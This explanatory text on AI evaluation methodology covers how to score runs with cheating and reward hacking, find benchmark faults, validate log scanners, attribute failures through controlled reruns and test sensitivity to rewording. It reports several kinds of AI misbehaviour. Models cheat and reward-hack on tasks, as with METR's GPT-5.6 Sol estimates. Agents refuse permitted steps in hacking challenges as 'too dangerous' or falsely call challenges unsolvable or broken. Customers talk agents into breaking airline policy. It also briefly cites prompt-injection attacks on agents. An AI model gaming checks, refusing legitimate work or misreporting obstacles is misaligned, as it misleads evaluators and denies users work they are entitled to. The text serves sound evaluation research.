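Without a rerun, each treatment requires guessing what the model would have done if the shortcut hadn't been there. An evaluator who leaves the passes alone assumes that it would have succeeded anyway, and one who counts them as failures assumes that it would have failed. An evaluator who drops them assumes that it would have done as well as in its other three trials, which is doubtful if models take shortcuts mainly when they are stuck.

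GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon varied widely depending on how METR scored cheating. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure and gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating runs raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting the cheating runs as successes gave more than 270 hours.

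METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement and had already warned that its task suite was unreliable above 16 hours. It used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The right default for scoring doubtful runs depends on the consequences of a mistake. A buyer who wants dependable work can reasonably count every cheating run as a failure, since the buyer doesn't want cheating either. An evaluator who has to rule out a dangerous capability should be more careful, because counting doubtful runs as failures lowers the estimate and makes the model look safer. That evaluator should also report the highest figure that the runs could support.

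For a whole test, how false failures are treated also matters. Model B had 58 real repairs, 12 false passes, 20 false failures and 10 ordinary failures. Suppose that in a rerun, with the answer file removed and the database program installed, B repairs 3 of the 12 false passes and 15 of the 20 false failures.

| 12 false passes | 20 false failures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | Count as failures | 58 of 100, or 58% |
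| Drop | Count as failures | 58 of 88, or 66% |
| Count as failures | Drop | 58 of 80, or 73% |
| Drop | Drop | 58 of 68, or 85% |
| Rerun | Rerun | 76 of 100, or 76% |

Rerunning is the best option when someone can repair the fault, because it replaces the guess with a measurement. But an evaluator who reruns only the failures, in case something went wrong, gives the model a second chance at those items and never rechecks its passes. A model with a 0.7 chance on each of 100 items would pass about 70 the first time and about 21 of the remaining 30 the second time. The evaluator would then report an accuracy of about 91%, which is actually the model's pass@2. Evaluators should therefore rerun every trial that a fault touched, whatever its result. If five of B's passes had also needed the database program, and B had found a way around it, the firm should rerun those five along with the 20 failures.

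An evaluator can usually correct a grading fault without a rerun by regrading the saved answers. The new grader should mark every model's answers, just as it should mark every trial. The leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard* lists Opus 4.5 at 77.78%, or 95.5% with manual validation, but gives no manually validated score for any other model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 62.22% with the same harness, and some of its failures may come from the same nine faulty tasks. The fair comparison for now is therefore 77.78% against 62.22%, while the 95.5% estimates how much of the benchmark Opus 4.5 can do.

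If no one can repair an item, like the paper with the missing dataset, the evaluator has to drop it for every model. Suppose the firm drops B's 32 doubtful items, and 18 of model A's 30 failures are among them. A passes 56 of the remaining 68 items, or 82%. If the firm dropped the items only for B, it would compare B's 85% on those 68 items with A's 70% on the full test and see a large gap, even though the two models are nearly level on the same items.

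Deciding which items to drop is also a matter of judgment. A team at Amazon had independently checked the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline and found 24 faulty ones, while Kirgis and colleagues found 25. Only 20 tasks were on both lists. Two language models that checked the same tasks flagged 35 and 33. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and they told the language models to look for faults only in failed runs. This is a sensible way to find false failures, but it can't find false passes, so correcting a benchmark this way will nearly always raise its scores.

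### Reporting the correction

Anyone who corrects a score should publish the raw score beside the corrected one, the number of trials affected, the rule for each type of fault and the score under the rules they rejected. OpenAI similarly asks evaluators to report, in cases of reward hacking, which apparent successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgment. Evaluators should also choose the rules before they see how they affect the score, because it is easy to justify a correction that helps a favoured model.

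Short accounts tend to leave out how the evaluator scored runs with reward hacking. OpenAI describes METR's revised estimate for GPT-5.4 as accounting "for only those instances without reward hacking", which could mean that METR dropped the other runs or counted them as failures. METR's standard method suggests that it counted them as failures, but a reader could not tell this from OpenAI's account alone. For Sol, the two methods gave estimates of 71 hours and 11.3 hours.

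The CORE-Bench correction has a similar gap, even though the team explained it unusually well. The published percentages correspond to 35 passes on 45 tasks before the correction and apparently 42 on 44 after it, but adding the eight new passes to 35 gives 43. Either one of the eight tasks had already passed, or the task that the team deleted as impossible had counted as a pass. The announcement doesn't list the individual tasks, so readers can't tell which.

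Enough corrections can turn a test into a different test. In January 2026 METR removed 15 tasks from its suite, edited 53 and added 73. Most of the removals and edits dealt with confusing descriptions, easy reward hacks or scoring errors. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new task set and to random variation between runs, and it thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It therefore gave the suite a new version number, re-estimated 14 models on it and published the old and new figures side by side.

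## Finding the cause of an error: logs and controlled reruns

An evaluator has to know what went wrong before choosing a correction, and can easily claim more than the evidence supports. Consider one of the 20 items that model B failed when the database program was missing. The software firm describes the error if it says that B's log contains the message "command not found". It locates the error if it says that the attempt went wrong at step 4, where B first tried to open the database. It names a cause if it says that B would have repaired the program had the database worked.

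Anyone can check the description against the log. Locating the error takes judgment, because B could have noticed the missing program at step 2 and planned around it. To test the claim about the cause, the firm has to install the program and rerun B, because the log doesn't show what B would have done with it. In the hypothetical rerun described earlier, B repaired 15 of the 20 items. The description was also true of the other five, but something besides the missing program also kept B from passing them.

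Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by labelling a finished transcript. This seems right, but reading a transcript takes little effort, and evaluators need to do it to know which reruns to try.

### From a pile of logs to a count

Researchers at the UK's AISI and several other organisations wrote *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) as a guide for evaluators. They recommend defining the purpose of the analysis, gathering the logs into a database, exploring them, narrowing the question, building a scanner, validating it and then using the results. A scanner is any automated way of finding a pattern in logs, from a keyword search to a language model with detailed instructions.

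Their example is Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. They ran each challenge ten times, for 400 attempts in total, and allowed any number of submissions and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The scores were lower than they expected, so they did the analysis to find out whether the test had worked.

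The database combines logs from several hacking tests, excludes incomplete runs and contains 1,247 transcripts from four models. Removing incomplete runs may hide the errors an evaluator is looking for, such as a crash in the test environment that ended a run early.

Then they read some of the low-scoring attempts. In several, the agent declined a key step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. To see how common this was, they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but further reading showed that it was inadequate because models refused in many different ways, especially across model generations, and some clear refusals contained none of the keywords. The keywords can also appear in honest work, such as when an agent writes that it was not able to reach a server.

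Logs can be read at random, but Dubois and colleagues also suggest picking out passes that took suspiciously few steps, attempts that ended close to a limit, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

The exploration narrowed their question from whether the test had worked to whether refusals were behind the failures. They then had a language model read each transcript in full and put it in one of four categories:

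- no refusal
- partial refusal, in which the agent objects but still makes real progress
- indirect refusal, in which it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, in which it keeps refusing and never tries

The scanner needed the whole transcript because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of classifying the attempt, so they rewrote its prompt. They also recommend prompting a scanner to give its explanation before its label and to cite the relevant passage, since scanners sometimes report things that are not in the log.

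### Checking the scanner against people

A scanner is a measuring instrument and needs testing like any other. People label a sample of logs, ideally without seeing the scanner's answers, and the evaluator compares the two sets of labels. Two figures summarise the comparison:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all real cases

A scanner with low precision raises false alarms, and one with low recall misses cases. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

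Kirgis and colleagues found 25 faulty tasks by hand in τ-Bench Airline, a customer service benchmark, and used language models to look for faulty tasks in the same benchmark. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25, which gave it a precision of 66%, a recall of 92% and an F1 score of 0.77. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better, with a precision of 73% and a recall of 96%. Both models work well as a first filter because they miss few faulty tasks, but deleting every task a model flagged would also remove about ten sound ones.

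The refusal scanner did much better. It reached an F1 score of 0.998 on whether a refusal had occurred and chose the right one of four categories 99% of the time. These results warrant some caution because one of the researchers supplied the human labels, a choice they defend by saying that refusals are fairly objective. They also name the scanner's model as GPT-5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, although they advise others to validate a scanner again whenever its model changes.

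When Dubois and colleagues reviewed the results, they found that some models had given up early, claiming that the challenge was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. They rewrote the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that abandon a challenge as unsolvable. This probably catches disguised refusals, but an agent that abandons a challenge because it really is broken would also be counted as refusing, and the evaluator would blame the model for a fault in the test.

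Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a scanner for shortcuts catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary logs. On a validation sample of 100 logs with shortcuts and 100 without, it makes 90 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, a precision of 95%. On 1,000 logs with only 10 shortcuts, it makes 9 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones, a precision of about 15%. Balanced samples are useful for measuring recall on rare behaviour, but the precision measured on them does not apply to the full set of logs.

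Even a perfect scanner can only identify what happened in the logs. Dubois and colleagues counted each model's refusals. They mention rerunning the attempts that contained refusals as a possible next step but report no such rerun, so we can't tell from the count how many of the refused challenges the models could have solved.

### The case of τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues offer four principles for what an evaluator may conclude from such labels. The first is to decide what the analysis is meant to test, because this sets the burden of proof. An evaluator looking for an agent that deletes a customer's database needs a scanner that misses nothing, and can check the few flagged cases by hand. If the question is whether a habit affects success, the evaluator also has to worry about false alarms.

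Evaluators should also confirm that the logs contain everything a judge needs. For example, a judge can't tell whether an agent cheated without seeing the agent's full instructions. Evaluators should check the labels against human ones, preferably on logs that weren't used to write the scanner's instructions. Finally, they should measure how the labels relate to outcomes, starting with how often the behaviour appears in passed and failed attempts. If nearly all the cheating occurs in failed attempts, it can't have raised the score much.

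Their search for faulty tasks in τ-Bench followed these principles. One sign they looked for was a task on which better agents did relatively worse. The language models then used a fixed procedure to check whether the agent in each failed attempt had followed the airline's written policy and the customer's instructions. If it had, they checked whether a fault in the task explained the failure. The researchers reviewed every task before settling on the 25 faulty ones.

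Removing those tasks nearly doubles the average pass^5, so they conclude that the original benchmark under-elicited performance by nearly 50%. This assumes that agents would do as well on repaired versions of the faulty tasks as on the sound ones, which nobody has tested.

The evidence is strongest for the nine tasks whose answer key contradicted the policy. It is weaker for the eight with ambiguous instructions, because the agent might have failed even if the instructions had been clear.

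They also examined whether customers could talk agents into breaking the rules. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in, which is useful for an airline choosing between them to know. They counted a violation as persuasion if it came after the customer's pressure and granted what the customer wanted. That rule is reasonable, but it infers the cause from the order of events. To establish the cause, the evaluator would have to rerun the conversations with a customer who asks once and doesn't insist.

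The same caution applies to any link between a label and an outcome. Suppose agents pass 60% of attempts without a tool error and 30% of attempts with one. The errors may have caused failures, or hard tasks may need more tool calls and so produce more errors. Kirgis and colleagues recommend statistically controlling for the task and the model, but advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

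Pakhomov and Nijkamp analyzed a benchmark of attacks on agents. Responses from online services carried the harmful instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks, and files on the agent's own computer carried most of the rest. The benchmark's designers had put the harmful instructions in service responses in 225 of the 266 tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify, or 84.6%, so the 84.9% figure does not by itself show that agents trust online services too much. After adjusting for the type of attack, they found no clear difference between the two routes.

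### The effect of one step

An experiment on a single step starts by defining the quantity it should measure. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, define the effect of replacing action a at step t with another action a′ as

θₜ(a, a′) = E[Y(a′) − Y(a) | everything before step t]

Y is the outcome of the attempt, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and E is the average over all the ways the attempt could continue. To estimate the effect, the evaluator restores the attempt to its state just before step t, lets the agent continue many times with the original action and many times with the replacement, and subtracts one success rate from the other.

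A judge that reads the whole transcript sees the later steps and usually the final result, which are partly consequences of the step it is judging. Many harmless steps look like the cause of failure in the one attempt where a failure followed them. The judge is conditioning on events that the action influenced, which creates a false association between action and outcome.

He and colleagues tested how hindsight affects a judge model's choice of which step caused an error, using 70 attempts by a coding agent to find the files a bug report concerned. They gave the same judge the same instructions and changed only whether it could see what happened after the step it was scoring. When it could, it chose a later step in 59 of the 70 attempts, and its choice moved by about half the length of the attempt on average. Two other judge models showed the same shift on a smaller set. The later choices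 are not necessarily worse, because no one knows which steps were decisive, but an answer that depends this much on hindsight does not measure the step's effect.

In 90% of cases, the whole-transcript judge picked a step that opened or revealed one of the correct files, whereas 41% of all steps did so. The judge seems to be good at finding steps that matter to the task, so its picks are a helpful guide to where to look.

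Restarting the attempt from the beginning gives the agent a new history, so it measures how a change affects the average attempt rather than why this attempt failed. Evaluators often want to know the average effect. The firm wants to know whether installing the database program raises B's score, and fresh attempts with and without the program are the right test. It needs the effect of a single step only if it wants to know where B went wrong, perhaps to give the developer a useful report.

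The effect of one step is also hard to measure. Suppose the firm lets B continue from the same point eight times with its original action and eight times with a better one, and B passes three times with the original and six times with the better one. The estimated effect is 37.5 percentage points, but a gap at least that large would appear about three times in ten even if the action made no difference.

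He and colleagues estimated effects at 190 points in 38 attempts, using 1,901 continuations that took 12.7 hours. Only 5.3% of the effects passed the usual test of statistical significance, about what chance alone would produce, and none survived a correction for the number of tests. The variation in outcomes between continuations depended mainly on the task, and hardly at all on the position of the step or the tool the agent used.

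The judge and the rerun method chose different steps in 97.1% of attempts, but this is not evidence that the judge was wrong. The rerun method chose among about five points per attempt, based on differences that were mostly random, while the judge chose among about 20 steps. The two methods would disagree almost every time even if the judge were perfect. The researchers had planned to treat the disagreement as evidence against judges, but dropped that plan for this reason.

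### What a fair rerun needs

A rerun is a fair test only if the restored attempt matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this in a test environment whose tools fail at random. They saved a snapshot at 24 points and confirmed that the restored data were identical to the original. The restored run still diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 of the 24 when it was 20%.

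The snapshot had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the tools failed at different moments. Saving the position too removed the divergence. The five restored copies had agreed with one another in every case and the final grades did not differ, so an evaluator who compared only the copies or the grades would have missed the fault. No language model took part in this test, and the effect on conclusions about a real agent is unknown.

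A rerun also needs a control, because an agent that tries again sometimes succeeds by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use what they call a paired placebo. They restore the attempt to the chosen step, insert a replacement action and let the same agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's own original action and subtract its success rate:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

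Without this control, repeated tries can make a step look like the cause of a failure when it isn't. *CausalFlow* (2026) attributes a failure to a step if at least one of several replacements for that step turns the failure into a success. If the agent has a 10% chance of recovering by itself on each try, and the evaluator tries five useless replacements once each, there is a 41% chance that at least one will seem to work (1 − 0.9⁵).

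Few researchers who analyse agents' failures restore a working state from the middle of an attempt and continue with the same agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two coders go through 41 papers that analyse such failures. One coder found this method in one paper, and the other found it in three.

### Editing the prompt and asking again

When the suspected cause is in the prompt, the evaluator can change the prompt and collect new answers without restoring anything. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this. The system collects 30 answers to each prompt, and a language model looks for unexpected behaviour in them. An investigator, also a language model, then makes various edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one. An investigation typically costs a dollar or two.

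In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in one of 30 answers.

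Gemma's answers usually traced each step correctly and then contradicted themselves in the summary, which suggests that the error didn't come from an inability to do the arithmetic. The investigator also ruled out some other explanations. Gemma made the mistake just as often when it saw the function without the surrounding code, and still made it 73% of the time when a comment explained what the two parameters did.

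Asking a model for its reasons, or reading them in its reasoning trace (the working that some models write out before they answer), is no substitute for an experiment, because the stated reasons can be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to choose two and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model chose it in all 30 answers, and its reasoning trace described the show as a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30. The show's fame was the same in both cases, so its place in the list mattered more.

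Reading transcripts is still a decent way to predict what an experiment will show. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 read transcripts and predicted whether particular edits would change Qwen3-8B's behaviour. Given one edit that changed the behaviour and one that didn't, it rated the first as more likely to do so about 81% of the time. Tools that describe a model's internal activity did not improve Opus's predictions. The test excluded behaviours without a clear cause, so the 81% figure would probably be lower for a random sample of errors.

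### How well automated diagnosis works

Failures in long attempts take people a long time to diagnose, so several research groups have tried using language models to do it. MAST, one of two 2025 projects that shaped this work, is a list of 14 kinds of failure that its developers drew from 150 transcripts of multi-agent systems. *Dittany* (2026) summarises them as problems with the design of the system, with coordination between agents, and with checking and ending the task. MAST's developers also observed that failures to check the work were common in successful attempts, so such a failure can't be enough on its own to make an attempt fail. A count of labels alone would not show this.

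*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed attempts in which the diagnoser has to name the responsible agent and the exact step where the error occurred. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual measures. Step accuracy is the share of attempts in which the diagnoser names the right step. Agent accuracy is the share in which the step it names belongs to the right agent, even if the step is wrong. High agent accuracy is much easier to achieve, because an attempt may have 40 steps but only four agents.

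Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, puts the best step accuracy on Who&When at about 14%. Finding the step that caused a failure is hard partly because mistakes spread. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) notes that the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the one that decided the outcome, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that later steps can look worse because they inherit an earlier mistake. That paper's method tries to shift blame back to the step where the trouble probably began.

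Scores on other collections are higher, but they may only reflect where the labelled errors tend to be. Canale and Soulis cite a 2026 analysis by Naagarajan and Streif, which found that always naming the last step would be right 67–96% of the time on existing tests. These tests presumably don't include Who&When, since a rule that accurate would have beaten every method Shah had in mind. On the failures whose decisive step a rerun could confirm, the rule did little better than chance.

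Newer tests are designed to have more reliable labels. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Who&When Pro replays successful attempts exactly up to some point and then inserts one error, which gives 12,326 cases with a known cause. This avoids disagreement over the labels, although inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make themselves.

Canale and Soulis score a diagnosis by whether it works, without using labels. The diagnoser reads a failed attempt in a simulated online shop, where an agent handles refunds, product recalls and damaged stock, and proposes one replacement action at one step. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo did. None of the models could fix five of the failures. The ranking below Grok 4.7 means little, because none of the differences between pairs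 of models remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

This is far more encouraging than 14%, but the two figures measure different things. A diagnoser in the simulated shop can succeed without finding the original mistake if it finds a point where the attempt can still be saved. If an agent overlooks a policy at step 10 and issues the wrong refund at step 60, opening the policy at step 59 might save the attempt. The shop also suits reruns unusually well, because anyone can restore the simulation exactly and the study kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat.

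This kind of score is good enough if the software firm wants B to work, but a developer who wants to know why B overlooks policies needs to find the original mistake.

### Failures with more than one cause

Most of these methods look for a single step that caused the failure, although some failures have no such step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), for instance, prompts a language model to find "the SINGLE critical step" and to prefer the earliest when several candidates look similar.

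Suppose that B also misreads the code on one of the five items it still failed after the firm installed the database program. Installing the program alone doesn't help because B still misreads the code, and giving B a hint about the code alone doesn't help because the program is missing. An evaluator who tests one change at a time would conclude that neither matters.

The opposite can happen when two factors do harm only in combination. Gemma's mistake about randomNum was of this kind, as the error rates under different parameter names show:

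| Parameter names | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| max and min | 87% |
| a and min | 17% |
| max and offset | 7% |
| a and b | 3% |

If the names had affected the error rate separately, the original pair would have led to errors about 21% of the time. Changing either name removes most of the errors, so two evaluators who each tested one name would both report having found the main cause.

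One solution is to test the factors together and share out the credit. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average gain from removing an obstacle over every order in which the evaluator could remove all of them. Suppose that B has a 90% chance of repairing a program once nothing stands in its way:

| Obstacles removed | Either one blocks the repair | Only both together block it |
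|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Only the missing program | 0% | 90% |
| Only the misreading | 0% | 90% |
| Both | 90% | 90% |

If either obstacle alone can block the repair, removing the first one doesn't raise the success rate, and removing the second raises it by 90 points. If the repair fails only when both obstacles are present, removing the first raises the rate by 90 points and removing the second adds nothing. Each obstacle's Shapley value, which is its average gain over the two orders of removal, is 45 points in both cases. But the firm has to fix both obstacles in the first case and only the cheaper one in the second, so evaluators should publish the success rate for each combination of obstacles beside the Shapley values.

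Shah tested this approach on simulated attempts with a known answer. Where two steps interacted, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 of the credit, and almost none to a third step that played no part. The total was 0.909, against a correct total of 0.91. This shows that the calculation works, but not that it is practical on real agents, where the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten suspected steps have 1,024 combinations, and each needs many continuations, so Shah's method tests only a random sample of the combinations.

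### Lists of causes fixed in advance

Evaluators with thousands of failures usually sort them into categories instead of testing each one, and the list of categories limits what they can find. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers*, fixed 15 categories beforehand and trained a model to assign each wrong answer the most relevant one. The model's labels agreed well with human labels (F1 score of 0.829).

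However, the categories describe answers, and some hardly explain what caused them. "Incorrect Answers" covers any response that does not match the correct answer to an objective question. An error caused by a missing tool or a faulty grader would have to go under "Others", if the sorter noticed the cause. The good agreement between people and the model shows that they apply the list in the same way, but it does not show that the list contains the real causes.

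A list of error types can also be built from the failures themselves. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets in its own words, then group the descriptions into 17 categories. The second most common error was leaving out something the question required. Researchers had rarely discussed this error, and a list drawn up in advance could easily have omitted it.

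But this method records only the first major error in each answer, so it doesn't show when a failure has several causes. It also asks the language model what is wrong with the answer, and all 17 categories describe mistakes by the model under test. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues list noise in the dataset among the possible reasons for a wrong answer. If the grader marked a correct answer wrong, the language model would probably still classify it as a factual or reasoning error. The method needs a category for faults in the test, and someone has to read the cases assigned to it.

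## Sensitivity to changes in the task

Suppose the software firm has deleted the answer file, installed the database program and corrected its scores. Those scores still come from 100 items, each worded in one way. Customers will describe their bugs in their own words, so the firm wants to know how much a score depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as wording, and whether the model notices the details that do matter.

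### Changes that should and should not alter the answer

An invariance test changes an item in a way that should not change the right answer, for example by rewording the question or reordering the facts. A directional test changes a fact or a number so that the right answer becomes a different, known one. Both come from CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020.

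The question "A baker sells 40 loaves on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. How many does she sell altogether?" has the answer 60. An invariance test might ask for the total over two days, given that she sold 40 loaves on Monday and half that number on Tuesday. A directional test might change 40 to 44, which makes the answer 66.

A model that has memorised the answer 60 and ignores the question passes the invariance test but fails the directional one, so an evaluator who only rewords questions would give it a perfect mark. A model that changes its answer whenever anything changes would pass a directional test that checked only for a different answer. The evaluator therefore has to check for the correct new answer.

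The same edit can serve for either test. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) gave small open models multiple-choice questions in which "None of these" replaced one option. The right answer stays the same if a wrong option is replaced, but becomes "None of these" if the right option is replaced. They made similar changes with "All of the above". In one example, a model had correctly traced a radio signal to cold atomic gas, but chose "All of the above" once that phrase replaced a wrong option.

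### Flips and the noise floor

Suppose a model passes 80 of the firm's 100 items. The firm rewords every item, runs the model again, and it passes 80 again.

| | Passes after rewording | Fails after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Passes before | 70 | 10 |
| Fails before | 10 | 10 |

The change in accuracy (the score after the change minus the score before it) is zero, because ten items went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. The flip rate (the share of items whose outcome differs between the two runs) is 20%. If the firm looked only at the score, it would conclude that wording makes no difference, but a customer who rephrased a request would have got a different outcome one time in five.

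However, some outcomes might have differed without any rewording, because models are partly random. If a model passes an item with probability p, the chance of a pass followed by a fail is p(1 − p), and the chance of a fail followed by a pass is the same. Two runs of the unchanged item therefore disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

If a model answers an item correctly with probability p, its result will flip between correct and incorrect across two independent runs of the same wording with probability 2p(1 − p). This noise floor is 0.18 at p = 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at p = 0.5. Only flips in excess of this rate count as sensitivity to rewording.

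The firm can't work out the floor from the model's score of 80%. If the model has a 0.8 chance of passing each item, two runs of the original wording would disagree on about 32 items, so 20 flips would be no sign of sensitivity. If it always passes 80 items and always fails the other 20, the floor is zero and the rewording caused all 20 flips. The firm has to run the original wording at least twice to estimate the floor.

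An evaluation should also run the new wording twice, because rewording can change how random the outcome is, for example by lowering the model's chance of passing an item from 0.9 to 0.6.

| Runs compared | Chance that they disagree |
|---|---|
| Original and original | 0.18 |
| Reworded and reworded | 0.48 |
| Original and reworded | 0.42 |

The average of the two floors is 0.33, so the excess is 0.09. In general, if the chance of passing is p before the change and q after it, the excess is exactly (p − q)², here 0.3². A 30-point drop in the chance of passing on every item would therefore add only nine flips per 100 items. Flip rates are easy to collect, but they are not very sensitive to moderate effects.

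With several trials per item, the firm can measure the effect directly. The per-item deviation is the success rate on the original wording minus the average success rate over several rewordings:

Dᵢ = aᵢ − āᵢ

The average of the deviations over all items is the drop in accuracy, and the individual deviations show which items accuracy changed on and in which direction. The individual deviations are also noisy. With ten trials on each of two wordings, an estimate of that 30-point drop would typically be off by about 18 points, so the firm can trust a pattern across many items much more than a large deviation on one.

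### GSM-Symbolic and the dispute over it

The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, into templates to generate new versions with different details. The models of the time did worse when the numbers changed (a directional test). Adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer (an invariance test) reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as evidence that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

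Critics soon questioned the study's statistics. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) used the study to show which conclusions a proper statistical analysis can and can't support. A later reanalysis of 20 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) found a statistically significant change in only about half of them under the original prompt. It also found that the new problems tended to contain larger numbers than the old ones, which makes the arithmetic harder. This seemed to explain about half of the remaining cases.

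A different problem was that some of the irrelevant clauses could be read as relevant. If the question about the baker added that "five of Tuesday's loaves were slightly burnt", she might have sold them or thrown them away. A model that subtracted five would be making a questionable guess about what the writer meant rather than a reasoning error. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, retested the clauses on recent frontier models and found that most of the effect disappeared without the clauses that might have affected the calculation.

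The study is weak evidence about today's models, and its most dramatic figure reflects ambiguous questions as well as sensitivity to changes in the task. It is still a fair warning that results on a single fixed set of problems can overstate a model's ability.

### Rewording the questions

Later studies have tried to separate kinds of rewording. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) made two new versions of each of three benchmarks. For one, a language model replaced words with synonyms. The other kept the words but changed the grammar, for example from active to passive. They tested 23 models, ranging in size from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but no leading model of 2026, so the results are only weak evidence about frontier models.

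On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, and changing the grammar lowered it by 1.6. The difference between the two effects was smaller on SQuAD, a reading test, where synonyms lowered scores by 3.4 points and grammar changes by 2.7. It was also smaller on AMEGA, a set of clinical cases. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of language.

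Their own example gives reason for doubt. The original item asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The version with synonyms changes this to "Ladder of necessities". The rewriting model had instructions to leave specialist terms alone, but it replaced the term that the question tests. A psychology student might well hesitate over the new version.

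Kostić and colleagues compared the order of the models before and after the changes using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. With synonyms, nearly every model lost points on MMLU but hardly any changed places (τ = 0.98), as we'd expect if the questions had become harder for all of them. The rankings changed more on SQuAD (0.93) and AMEGA (0.89). On SQuAD, for instance, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from eighth to twelfth. Changes in rank matter more to someone choosing between models than a drop in score that all the models share.

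Larger models also lost more accuracy on MMLU than smaller ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are more fragile, because a model that knows few of the answers has little accuracy to lose. The smallest model, Gemma-3-270m, scored 13.3% on the original questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and gained 0.3 points with synonyms. It would therefore do almost perfectly on an invariance test. On the other two benchmarks, larger models tended to lose less.

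In *Position*, which first appeared in 2025, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that evaluators should state what they mean by capability before measuring it. They use wording as their test case and examine its effect on individual items. They gave seven open models eight simple tasks, such as deciding which of two words rhymes with a third, and sampled 20 of about 150 human-checked phrasings for each question. The models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, had between 1 and 7 billion parameters and were far behind the frontier.

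Accuracy on the original phrasing differed from the average over the new phrasings by up to 15 points on a task, and was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. On the rhyming task, the original phrasing made one model look worse than it was and two others look better. On a task about causation, two small models beat larger ones from the same family with the original phrasing, but the larger ones did better across the 20 phrasings. Averaging over several phrasings therefore seems sensible, and it also makes the estimates less uncertain.

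They also calculated how far the result on each phrasing lay, on average, from the mean for its question. This figure ranged from 10 to 50 points, but the noise floor may account for much of it. Jo and Wilson apparently collected one answer to each phrasing, with the models set to answer quite randomly. Each result was therefore either right or wrong, and the average distance from the mean for such results is 2p(1 − p), the same formula as the noise floor. A model with a 0.5 chance of answering each phrasing correctly would produce a figure close to 50 points even if the wording had no effect on it. The differences of up to 15 points are better evidence of sensitivity to wording, because each is an average over hundreds of questions.

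### Seven kinds of change on the same problems

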